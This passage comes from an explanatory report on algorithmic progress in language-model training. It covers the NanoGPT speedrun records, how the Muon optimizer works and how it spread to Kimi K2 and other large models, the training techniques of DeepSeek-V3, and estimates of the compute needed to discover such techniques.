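The three factors multiply to about 32, and the difference from the total of 31 is due to rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for more than half of the gain and inventions for about a seventh.

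METR's scale of depth runs from shallow (upgrading a library or tuning a setting) through moderate and deep to breakthrough (new research that others adopt widely). Shallow and moderate ideas together account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep and breakthrough ideas. Muon's record alone cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, so it accounts for more than half of the remaining speedup.

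The share of imports is large mostly because the baseline was old. Karpathy's program reproduced a model from 2019, and by 2024 other researchers had published five years of improvements that it didn't use. The early contestants worked through this backlog, and only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention. Of the 57 records that followed, a third were inventions. The large share of imports is therefore not good evidence that a laboratory already using the latest methods could get most of its gains from other people's papers.

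Inventions did not give especially large speedups. Muon accounts for a factor of 1.26 out of the 1.6, which leaves about 1.3 for all the later inventions together. Training time roughly halved over the same period, so the inventions, which were a third of the records, supplied about a third of the speedup.

### Three records of different depth

**Record 7, a library upgrade.** On 18 October 2024, Jordan moved the program to version 2.5.0 of PyTorch, the software library it runs on, and the time fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The gain came from work that PyTorch's developers had done for their own reasons, not from a new idea in the recipe. Any user of the library could have had a similar benefit by installing the new version.

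**Record 12, FlexAttention.** In a Transformer, the computation needed to compare each position with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. The speedrun program had been cutting its text into pieces of 1,024 tokens and comparing positions only within each piece. PyTorch had just released FlexAttention, a tool that lets programmers specify which positions to compare and computes those comparisons efficiently. A contestant used it to process stretches of 64,000 tokens, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR counts this among the relatively shallow contributions because the contestant essentially moved the program to somebody else's sophisticated library. But the speedup, a factor of 1.43, was larger than that from all the inventions after Muon combined.

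**Record 58, Paired Head Attention.** An attention layer contains several "heads", which ordinarily make their comparisons separately. This record joined them in pairs, an idea for which METR found no clear precedent, and cut the time by 3.1%. In a follow-up study in July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants, who had set 25 records between them. One said that they had tried roughly 30 ideas over about three days of a Christmas break, and this was the one that worked. The work took about 28 hours, including eight spent tuning the successful idea. This record also introduced the bug that ClassicLarry later fixed, which saved half a second.

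The three kinds of work look similar in the official list but drew on very different knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about the speedrun could have made the PyTorch upgrade, but Paired Head Attention took someone who knew the program well and was willing to spend a holiday on ideas that mostly failed.

### How fast is that?

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is 6.5-fold a year, but that rate is a poor guide to future progress because the contestants spent the first eight months catching up with published research. From February 2025 to March 2026, the record time fell from 3.00 to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 1.9-fold a year.

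Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments described in the previous section, estimates the speedrun's rate of progress at about 1.6 times a year. He gets this lower figure by treating the competition as a replay of progress since 2019. Spreading the speedrun's 28-fold gain in FLOP over the seven years since GPT-2 gives 1.61 times a year. METR notes that Parker Whitfill independently reached a similar rate.

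Gundlach asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate the tokens and FLOP that each record used. FLOP fell almost in step with time, and all other savings came to a factor of only about 1.1. Jordan's own figures give a rough check on this. By early 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens where Karpathy's had needed 10 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while the time had fallen 15-fold. For a model of roughly constant size, that leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything except the shorter training. (The PyTorch upgrade alone gave 1.09, so some other changes must have made each token slower to process.)

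This is somewhat reassuring for studies that measure progress only in FLOP. However, Karpathy's 2024 program already used FlashAttention and other well-optimized software, so the contestants had less to gain from running the same arithmetic faster. Those gains may have been larger earlier in the history of GPT-2.

The annual rate also matches the 1.58 times that Gundlach's earlier experiments gave for small training budgets between 2012 and 2023. He calls the agreement suspiciously close, and it does look partly coincidental, because the experimental figure includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, whereas GPT-2 was already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both studies cover, the estimated gain is 2.85 times based on the experiments and 6.77 times based on the speedrun. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks don't carry over to larger models and that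 contestants have over-optimized for this one test, but he also thinks his experiments probably missed some real innovations.

METR quotes two estimates of the total gain since 2019, 707 times from Whitfill and about 75 times from Gundlach, but they measure different things. Whitfill's estimate is how much faster training has become on fixed hardware. It includes savings in FLOP as well as methods that perform the same FLOP faster, such as FlashAttention and less precise number formats. Gundlach's 75 is a reduction in cost. It is close to $50,000, a high estimate of what the largest GPT-2 cost to train in 2019, divided by the $672 Karpathy spent reproducing it in 2024. If the figure comes from that calculation, it includes the effect of cheaper chips and excludes the gains from the speedrun.

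Gundlach's other numbers are much closer to Whitfill's. He estimates that the speedrun's gain was a factor of about 30, that better data and better use of data gave about 10 for a small GPT-2, and that earlier improvements in the use of the chips gave about 2.25. These multiply to 675. The match is partly luck, since he warns that his prices and data figures could easily be off by a factor of four. But it suggests that the two analysts disagree more about what to count than about what happened. With the gain from data included, Gundlach's annual rate rises from 1.6 to about 2.2.

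### Missing failures

The list has a severe survivorship bias because contestants get onto it only by beating the record. It contains 77 successes and no failed attempts, so anyone judging the research by it would underestimate the difficulty. Both of METR's interviewees said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contestant spent about 20 hours looking for a promising hypothesis and only three to five hours tuning it, for a gain of 0.7%.

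The Yale students are an exception, because djdumpling published an account of their failures. They tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made the program worse. They think several newer optimizers failed because these rely on running averages or similar records of past steps, which need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and by then a speedrun is nearly over. They tried training on short stretches of text first and longer ones later, which should have saved about three seconds, but each change of length forced the software to recompile the program, and recompiling took more time than the shorter texts saved. They also gave each attention head an adjustable setting for how sharply it focuses, but within 200 steps training had returned every head's setting to about its starting value.

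The successful change was a small correction that subtracts from each token's attention output the part that only repeats the token's own information. At a fixed strength, it narrowly missed the target loss in every run. Letting the model learn a separate strength for each head lowered the loss enough to drop 30 training steps. In tests on newer H200 chips, dropping those steps without the correction saved 1.64 seconds but missed the target. Adding the correction took 1.09 seconds and met the target, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds.

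The change took about 15 lines of code. Someone who read only those lines would learn nothing about the other attempts and might repeat them. A bare list of failures could also mislead, so a record of a failure is useful mainly when it includes the reason, though the reason is often a guess. The optimizers that needed more than 1,500 steps might do well in a longer run, and djdumpling suggests trying them on the competition's larger model. Several of the students' early versions also contained bugs, which made it hard to tell whether the idea or the code was at fault.

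### How far to trust the labels

METR's author classified the records with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, METR labels the record for representing pairs of tokens an invention but traces its parts to a 2017 technique and recent work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so "adapted" would also have been reasonable. Some records also bundle several changes under a single label. Record 9 introduced new skip connections, a gradual start for one optimizer setting and a cap on the model's output scores.

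METR's July study gives another reason for caution about AI judgments of depth. METR asked an AI model to estimate how long each record had taken, based on the code and the discussion around it. For one small change, the model estimated about seven hours, but the contestant reported 40, much of it spent reading. Hours of work are not the same as depth, but an AI model that judges depth has to rely on much the same written evidence.

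So the exact factors of 6.7, 3.0 and 1.6 are uncertain. The shift from importing known improvements to inventing new ones is more believable, because contestants who start with an old program can be expected to use up the known improvements first.

### Does it carry over to larger models?

The rules also limit what kinds of improvement can appear. Contestants can't change the training text, although Patel and Han found that better text had contributed more than better recipes since 2019. In January 2025 one person got the time down to 2.77 minutes, well ahead of the record, by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan called the run very interesting but didn't count it, because it broke the rule. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a rival competition, fixes the amount of text at 100 million tokens and leaves computing time unlimited. This allows optimizers that need a lot of computation and large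 models with heavy safeguards against memorizing the text, both of which would be too slow for the speedrun.

The speedrun is also limited by its small size. With 124 million parameters and 0.73 billion tokens, a run takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is too little compute to show the benefit of a method that helps only in large runs. Other methods help only in small runs, and Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to work at scale. He is most doubtful of those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores.

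Jordan tested how well the gains carry over to a larger model. He scaled the program of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the large GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, for $233. Karpathy's program had cost $576, so the gain was about 2.5-fold, compared with about 3.5-fold on the small model by then. The comparison is rough, because the first gain is for reaching a test score and the second for reaching a loss, but it suggests that most of the early improvements still work on a model twelve times larger. Gundlach likewise found similar, though slightly smaller, gains on the competition's 350-million-parameter model. However, contestants made most of the progress there by carrying over the small model's improvements all at once, which weakens this evidence.

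Other people have also used methods from the speedrun in their own programs. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the recent improvements to nanochat, his program for matching GPT-2 cheaply, originated there. Nanochat is tiny by commercial standards. METR's example of a successful transfer to commercial scale is Muon, which the developers of two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted.

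## The Muon optimizer: from a small competition to very large models

Muon first appeared in October 2024 as the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun. Nine months later Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several million times as much as a speedrun takes today. The developers published code or a report at each stage, so outsiders can see how much of the method the next team could copy and how much it had to work out for itself.

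### How the algorithm works

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, tables of numbers that the network uses to transform data. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape whose entries give the effect of each weight on the loss. Many optimizers also use momentum, a running sum of gradients in which older ones gradually fade, to smooth out the noise of single batches. SGD and Adam adjust each weight separately, ignoring its position in the matrix.

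Muon keeps the momentum but treats the matrix as a whole. At step t it computes

M_t = μ·M_(t−1) + G_t

O_t = orthogonalize(M_t)

W_t = W_(t−1) − η·O_t

Here G is the gradient, M the momentum, W the weights and η the learning rate. The constant μ, usually 0.95, sets how slowly old gradients fade.

The second line is new. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Orthogonalizing the matrix keeps the patterns and sets every strength to 1. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster program for this step, gives the standard definition: if M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, the result is UVᵀ.

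Jordan had noticed that a few patterns dominate the updates that SGD and Adam make to a Transformer. He speculated that Muon helps by strengthening rarer, weaker patterns that still matter for learning.

Take a momentum matrix M = [3, 8; 0, 3], where the semicolon separates the two rows. It splits into two patterns:

M = 9 × [0.3, 0.9; 0.1, 0.3] + 1 × [0.3, −0.1; −0.9, 0.3]

The first pattern is nine times as strong as the second, so SGD would move the weights almost entirely along the first. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 1, and their sum is O = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]. The bottom-left entry of M is zero because the two patterns cancel there. Neither SGD nor Adam would change that weight at this step, while Muon changes it as much as any other.

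Computing the patterns exactly at every step would be far too slow. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, an operation that AI chips do very fast. The program first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then applies the following formula five times:

X ← a·X + b·(XXᵀ)X + c·(XXᵀ)²X

This leaves the patterns unchanged and turns each singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. Jordan's coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. In the example, the division turns 9 and 1 into 0.994 and 0.110. Over the five steps, the larger value becomes 0.71, 1.11, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.70, and the smaller one becomes 0.37, 1.05, 0.68, 1.13 and 0.75. The two values end up nearly equal, although neither settles at 1.

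Jordan deliberately accepted this inaccuracy. The simpler formula 1.5·X − 0.5·XXᵀX, given in *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, makes the singular values converge to exactly 1, but it multiplies small ones by only about 1.5 per step, compared with 3.4 for Jordan's. He found that final values between 0.7 and 1.3 did not harm the loss. Moonshot later tried ten steps instead of five and got a more accurate result but no better model. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) describes it as an open problem whether the version used in practice is guaranteed to converge.

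### An invention with many ancestors

METR labelled Muon an invention, but nearly every part of it has a precedent. Mathematicians published Newton-Schulz iterations for this purpose around 1970. The closest relative among optimizers is Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built up from past gradients. Without that history, its update reduces to

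(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = U·Σ^(−1/2)·Σ·Σ^(−1/2)·Vᵀ = UVᵀ

which is Muon without momentum. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024, suggested Newton-Schulz iteration as a cheap way to compute it, and sent Jordan their paper. The documentation of Optax, a library of optimizers, simply calls Muon a variant of Shampoo.

Tuddenham and colleagues had come even closer in 2022. They orthogonalized the gradient before applying momentum, but well-tuned SGD outperformed their method in their best experiment. Jordan found that applying momentum first worked better. Carlson and colleagues had trained networks with orthogonalized gradients in 2015, but Jordan added them to his account only in July 2025. It would be as fair to say that Jordan adapted Muon from earlier work as to say that he invented it.

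None of these papers provided the order of the two operations, the fast coefficients or good evidence that the method beat a well-tuned Adam. Jordan's group supplied all three. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released the code in *Muon*, with brief advice that anyone replacing a well-tuned AdamW needs to retune only Muon's learning rate. Jordan also wrote a long blog post explaining the design and reporting findings that no theory had fully predicted, such as that AdamW should still train the model's output layer.

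The post credits Muon with making the speedrun 1.35 times faster, though the official record times differ by a factor of 1.26. It also reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the largest GPT-2 after 10 hours of training with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, whether engineers could spread the Newton-Schulz step over a large cluster, and whether Muon would help with fine-tuning.

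### What Moonshot had to add

Moonshot took up these questions within months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, kept Jordan's coefficients, his five steps and his momentum setting, but found that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until the 16-bit numbers used to store them lost precision, a problem that Jordan's short runs gave little chance to see. They fixed this by adding weight decay, an old technique from AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but Muon with it reached a lower final loss than either plain Muon or AdamW.

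The second change concerned the size of the updates. For a full-rank matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of the entries of UVᵀ add up to the smaller of A and B. Since there are A × B entries, the typical entry has size 1/√max(A, B). In the two-by-two example that is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is indeed the root mean square of 0.6 and 0.8. In a matrix whose longer side is 1,024 it is 1/32, and in one whose longer side is 16,384 it is only 1/128. One learning rate therefore produces large steps in some layers and tiny ones in others. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by √max(A, B) to cancel the effect, and then by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates:

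W_t = W_(t−1) − η·(0.2·√max(A, B)·O_t + λ·W_(t−1))

The λ term is the weight decay. Jordan's code already had a correction for shape, but it was equivalent to this one only if all the matrices had the same number of columns. Matching AdamW also let a team keep the learning rate and weight decay it had already tuned for AdamW.

The third addition was a program for running Muon on large clusters. AdamW updates each weight separately, so engineers can split a matrix across many chips and have each chip update its own piece, but Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. Liu and colleagues had each chip gather the pieces, run the Newton-Schulz step and keep only the part of the result it needed. They report no noticeable delay on their own cluster. Jordan had estimated an overhead of 0.5% for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that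 his estimate assumes no chip repeats another's work, and in Moonshot's program many do.

To measure the gain, Liu and colleagues trained five pairs of models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, after an extensive search for good AdamW settings. Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Their fitted exponents are 0.054 for AdamW and 0.052 for Muon. If we take these at face value, the gain shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute, but the difference between the exponents is so small that it could easily be due to rounding or noise.

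They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. After 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with a matching model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, and the AdamW model scored 29.3. The two were nearly equal on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (60.4 and 60.2), and Moonlight did slightly worse on one reasoning test. The results on Jordan's question about fine-tuning were mixed. Fine-tuning with Muon helped when the model had also been pretrained with Muon, but Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from another company, scored 85.8 on a mathematics test after fine-tuning with Muon and 89.8 after fine-tuning with Adam. Anyone who starts from an older public model may therefore gain nothing from switching to Muon.

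Moonshot released its cluster program and the model's weights at several stages of training, but not the training text. The next team could copy all three additions without repeating the experiments behind them.

### The attention problem in Kimi K2

Liu and colleagues had noticed a worrying sign in Moonlight's attention scores. An attention head computes these scores from two vectors, called the query and the key, and they determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In some layers the largest scores rose above 100 early in training, but they later fell and the run finished smoothly. AdamW kept the scores under better control.

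The problem persisted in a larger trial. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its next model, describes a test run of a model with 53 billion parameters in which the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores of that size can cause sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes ruin a run. Two published remedies were inadequate. One caps the scores after the model has computed them, but the queries and keys that produce them can keep growing. The other, QK-Norm, rescales the queries and keys, but it doesn't work with the compressed form of attention that Kimi K2 uses, which never computes the full keys when the finished model runs.

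Moonshot's own remedy, QK-Clip, adjusts the weights after each training step. It checks the largest score S in every head, and if S is above 100, it multiplies both the weights that produce the head's queries and those that produce its keys by √(100/S). If the score is 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which reduces the score to 100 because the score is a product of the two. One component that all heads share needs slightly different treatment. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss. About 13% of the heads needed clipping during the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that.

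The report hypothesizes that because Muon strengthens all patterns equally, its updates may be more likely to reinforce patterns that are already strong in the weights. The attention score multiplies two such weight matrices together, which would compound the effect. The speedrun could not have revealed this problem, because its contestants had been using QK-Norm since soon after Muon arrived.

The threshold of 100 doesn't suit every model either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model has scores of about 4,800 before any further training, and that fine-tuning with Muon hardly changes them. Clipping was unnecessary in that case, and using Moonshot's threshold would have altered more than two dozen heads.

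The Chinese company Zhipu AI also used Muon to train GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model. The model's technical report lists the same five steps, momentum and factor of 0.2 as Moonshot's. Because GLM-4.5 uses a more conventional form of attention, Zhipu could control the scores more easily, with QK-Norm. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, and credits the optimizer with faster and more stable training.

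A programmer now hardly needs these reports to use Muon, because PyTorch includes it as a standard optimizer, with Jordan's coefficients and a weight decay of 0.1 as defaults. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), Muon and its variants are clearly overrepresented among the most capable models whose optimizer is public.

### Most published improvements have done worse

Muon's success is unusual. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly either minor changes or developed in that same codebase. The researchers suspected that the gains depended on details of implementation. If so, the knowledge missing from the papers would be largely relational in Collins's sense, although some of the original gains may never have been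 real.

Claims of better optimizers have a particularly bad record. In his post, Jordan says the literature is full of methods that were claimed to beat AdamW but that nobody adopted, and he blames researchers for not tuning AdamW properly before the comparison. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested this explanation on eleven optimizers, including AdamW. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped, and they extrapolated from those results to set up the largest size.

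The charge was correct. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from OpenAI's GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues made AdamW twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. Many of the new optimizers were claimed to give a twofold speedup, so a badly tuned baseline could account for all of it. Giving two optimizers the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

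No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and the others that treat matrices as wholes did best. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the small models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon also lost its lead over two of these others, Soap and Kron, when the models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text.

Moonshot's twofold gain is hard to reconcile with these results. Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW carefully and gave Muon settings chosen for AdamW, which should have favoured AdamW if anything. But they fitted their curves only to models trained on roughly the Chinchilla amount of text. Another weakness is that they compared Moonlight and its twin before the learning rate had come down. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls, so a lead at 1.2 trillion tokens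 may not last to the end of training.

Careful testers also disagree. In a study from the same year, Semenov and colleagues found that two improved versions of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's most thorough tests used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, which suits a machine with a few chips, while Wen's used at least 400,000. If Wen and colleagues are right, which optimizer performs best in a test can depend on how much hardware the tester has.

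### How much is Muon worth in a very large run?

No public experiment directly tests whether Muon keeps its advantage at a trillion parameters. The Kimi K2 report relies on earlier, smaller comparisons for its claim that Muon beats AdamW, and training a second full-sized model with AdamW would have doubled the cost. If the decline that Wen and colleagues measured continued, little of the gain would remain at that size.

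Jordan's best argument for Muon was that anyone who could make AdamW work as well would set a new speedrun record by switching back to it, since AdamW takes less time per step. When he wrote this, seven people had set twelve further records with Muon. This is strong evidence, but only about small models. Companies that pay for large runs have a similar incentive to drop a method that doesn't help, and several have chosen Muon. That is some evidence that it works at scale, although a company can't retrain a trillion-parameter model to check its decision the way a speedrunner can retrain a small one.

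Batch size may explain part of the puzzle. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. At the ordinary batch size, Muon matched or outperformed AdamW. With larger batches, Muon's results kept improving and AdamW's did not. Large batches let a company spread a run over more chips and shorten it, so Muon could be very useful to a company that wants to finish training quickly, even if it saves little compute. Wen and colleagues counted the tokens needed to reach a given loss, which mostly leaves out this benefit.

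The same experiments revealed another exception to the instructions. Jordan's post says that Muon can train convolutional weights, which are common in image networks, if they are first flattened into a matrix. The 30-billion-parameter model has similar weights in its Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, but the testers found that those layers learned better with AdamW.

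## DeepSeek-V3: a published recipe and the models built on it

The compressed attention in Kimi K2 came from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, which had published it fourteen months earlier. DeepSeek used it again in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes most of the model's training recipe, including the network's dimensions, the optimizer settings, the full learning-rate schedule and the techniques that kept 2,048 chips busy.

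DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If only the parameters in use are counted, the formula C = 6ND gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the same as for Kimi K2. DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.6 million, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour.

Few of V3's main ideas were new. DeepSeek had tried several of them in its earlier models and took the rest from other laboratories, usually with changes.

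### Many small experts

Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Google had built very large Transformers this way by 2020. In January 2024 DeepSeek introduced DeepSeekMoE, which made two changes. It split the experts into smaller ones and had the router pick more of them for each token, and it added a shared expert that processes every token, so that the other experts don't each have to learn the same common knowledge.

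In V3, 58 of the 61 layers each have 256 small experts and a shared one, and the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. A layer with 64 experts, each four times as large, would need the same computation if the router picked two per token, but it would have only 2,016 possible combinations, compared with about 400 trillion in V3. The experts hold about 97% of the model's parameters, and most of them are not used for any one token.

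The lowest estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts are about 2x. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses, based on a commenter's suggestion, that the gain from DeepSeek's version may be closer to 3x.

### Balancing the load

An unconstrained router may send most tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts then become a bottleneck, and the other experts learn very little. Developers usually prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the training loss. But the penalty also discourages unevenness that would have helped the model predict text.

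DeepSeek's alternative gives each expert i an adjustable bias bᵢ. The router computes a score sᵢ for how well the expert suits the token and picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose two experts are candidates for the eighth place, an overloaded one with a score of 0.62 and an underloaded one with a score of 0.60. The gap closes by 0.002 per step, so after eleven steps the router picks the second expert instead. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the layer still weights their outputs by the original scores.

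DeepSeek researchers had published this method in August 2024, after testing it on small models. For the V3 report, they repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters. Removing the auxiliary loss raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3, but slightly lowered the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek kept a very weak auxiliary loss in V3 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

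### Latent attention and its memory saving

To generate each new token, every attention head uses the keys of all earlier tokens and their values, the vectors that carry the tokens' content. The program stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, which limits how long a text the model can handle.

Byrnes describes earlier attempts to shrink the key-value cache. Multi-query attention, from 2019, made all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saved a lot of memory but made the model worse. Grouped-query attention, from 2023, was a compromise in which each small group of heads shared a set. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its previous model, V2, in May 2024.

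Latent attention compresses each token's internal vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, into a vector c with only 512. Each head i can then compute its key and value from c:

c = W_D·h,  kᵢ = W_(K,i)·c,  vᵢ = W_(V,i)·c

The program stores c and discards the rest. It doesn't even need to rebuild the keys, because the comparison with a query qᵢ can be rearranged:

qᵢ·kᵢ = qᵢᵀ·W_(K,i)·c = (W_(K,i)ᵀ·qᵢ)·c

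The model multiplies the new query by a matrix once and compares the result directly with every stored c. Rotary position encoding would prevent this because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek therefore put the position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

V3 has 128 heads, and each head's keys and values have 128 numbers. The storage per token in each layer is therefore:

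- standard attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers
- latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers

Latent attention reduces the memory needed per token 57-fold. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a token takes about 4.0 megabytes with standard attention and 70 kilobytes with latent attention. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, the totals are 524 gigabytes and 9.2 gigabytes. The chips DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so with standard attention one conversation of that length would need seven of them.

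The factor of 57 overstates the practical saving, because by 2024 few developers of large models still used standard attention. Grouped-query attention with eight groups, as in Meta's Llama 3, would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, only 3.6 times as many as latent attention. DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as standard attention.

### Predicting a second token

Multi-token prediction gives the model more to learn from each position in the text. In April 2024 researchers at Meta trained models to predict several future tokens at once, with a separate output component guessing each one independently. DeepSeek made the guesses sequential. An extra Transformer layer receives the main model's internal state together with the true next token, and predicts the token after that. The training loss becomes

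L = L_next + λ·L_second

where DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

In a test on a large model, training with an extra layer raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and lowered the MMLU score from 67.5 to 66.6. The developer can remove the layer after training, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The developer can also keep it to predict upcoming tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up text generation.

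### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. In theory, 8-bit numbers double the speed of matrix multiplication, but eight bits can represent at most 256 values. The program has to rescale a matrix to fit the range those values cover, and one unusually large entry then pushes the small entries toward zero. Several companies had published 8-bit methods since 2022, but hardly anyone had reported using them to train a very large model.

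DeepSeek gave each group of 128 consecutive activations (the numbers that flow between layers) and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so an outlier can damage only its own group. DeepSeek found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long lists of products, so its program moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It kept the attention calculation, the router and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. On test models with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from a 16-bit training run.

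This part depends most on particular hardware, and some of its supporting engineering is old. To hide the time chips spend exchanging data, DeepSeek borrowed a way of dividing up a chip's work from a 2014 paper on graphics processors, published three years before the Transformer.

### What the discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to estimate how much computing it takes to find techniques like these. He listed 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including ablations, and noted the total speed of their hardware.

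| Technique | Year | FLOP in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit training (FP8-LM) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
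| Multi-token prediction (DeepSeek-V3) | 2024 | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight chips. Meta's experiments on multi-token prediction used nearly ten thousand times as much computation. Across the catalogue, the FLOP per technique grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware's speed grew 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

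A quarter of the techniques needed almost no FLOP. Most of these perform the same arithmetic in a more convenient order or spread it over more chips, so a short test is enough to check them, though it may need a big cluster. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training state among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett asked whether a legal limit on computing would slow such discoveries. He found that about half the techniques would have fit under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

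The catalogue supports that conclusion better for the past than for the present. All eight techniques dated 2024, including DeepSeek's five, took more than GPT-2's roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hardware result is weaker still, because 13 of the 36 entries, including all of DeepSeek's, have no hardware figure. Barnett expects that, if the trends continue, by 2028 the median technique that needs real computation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then restrict algorithmic research.

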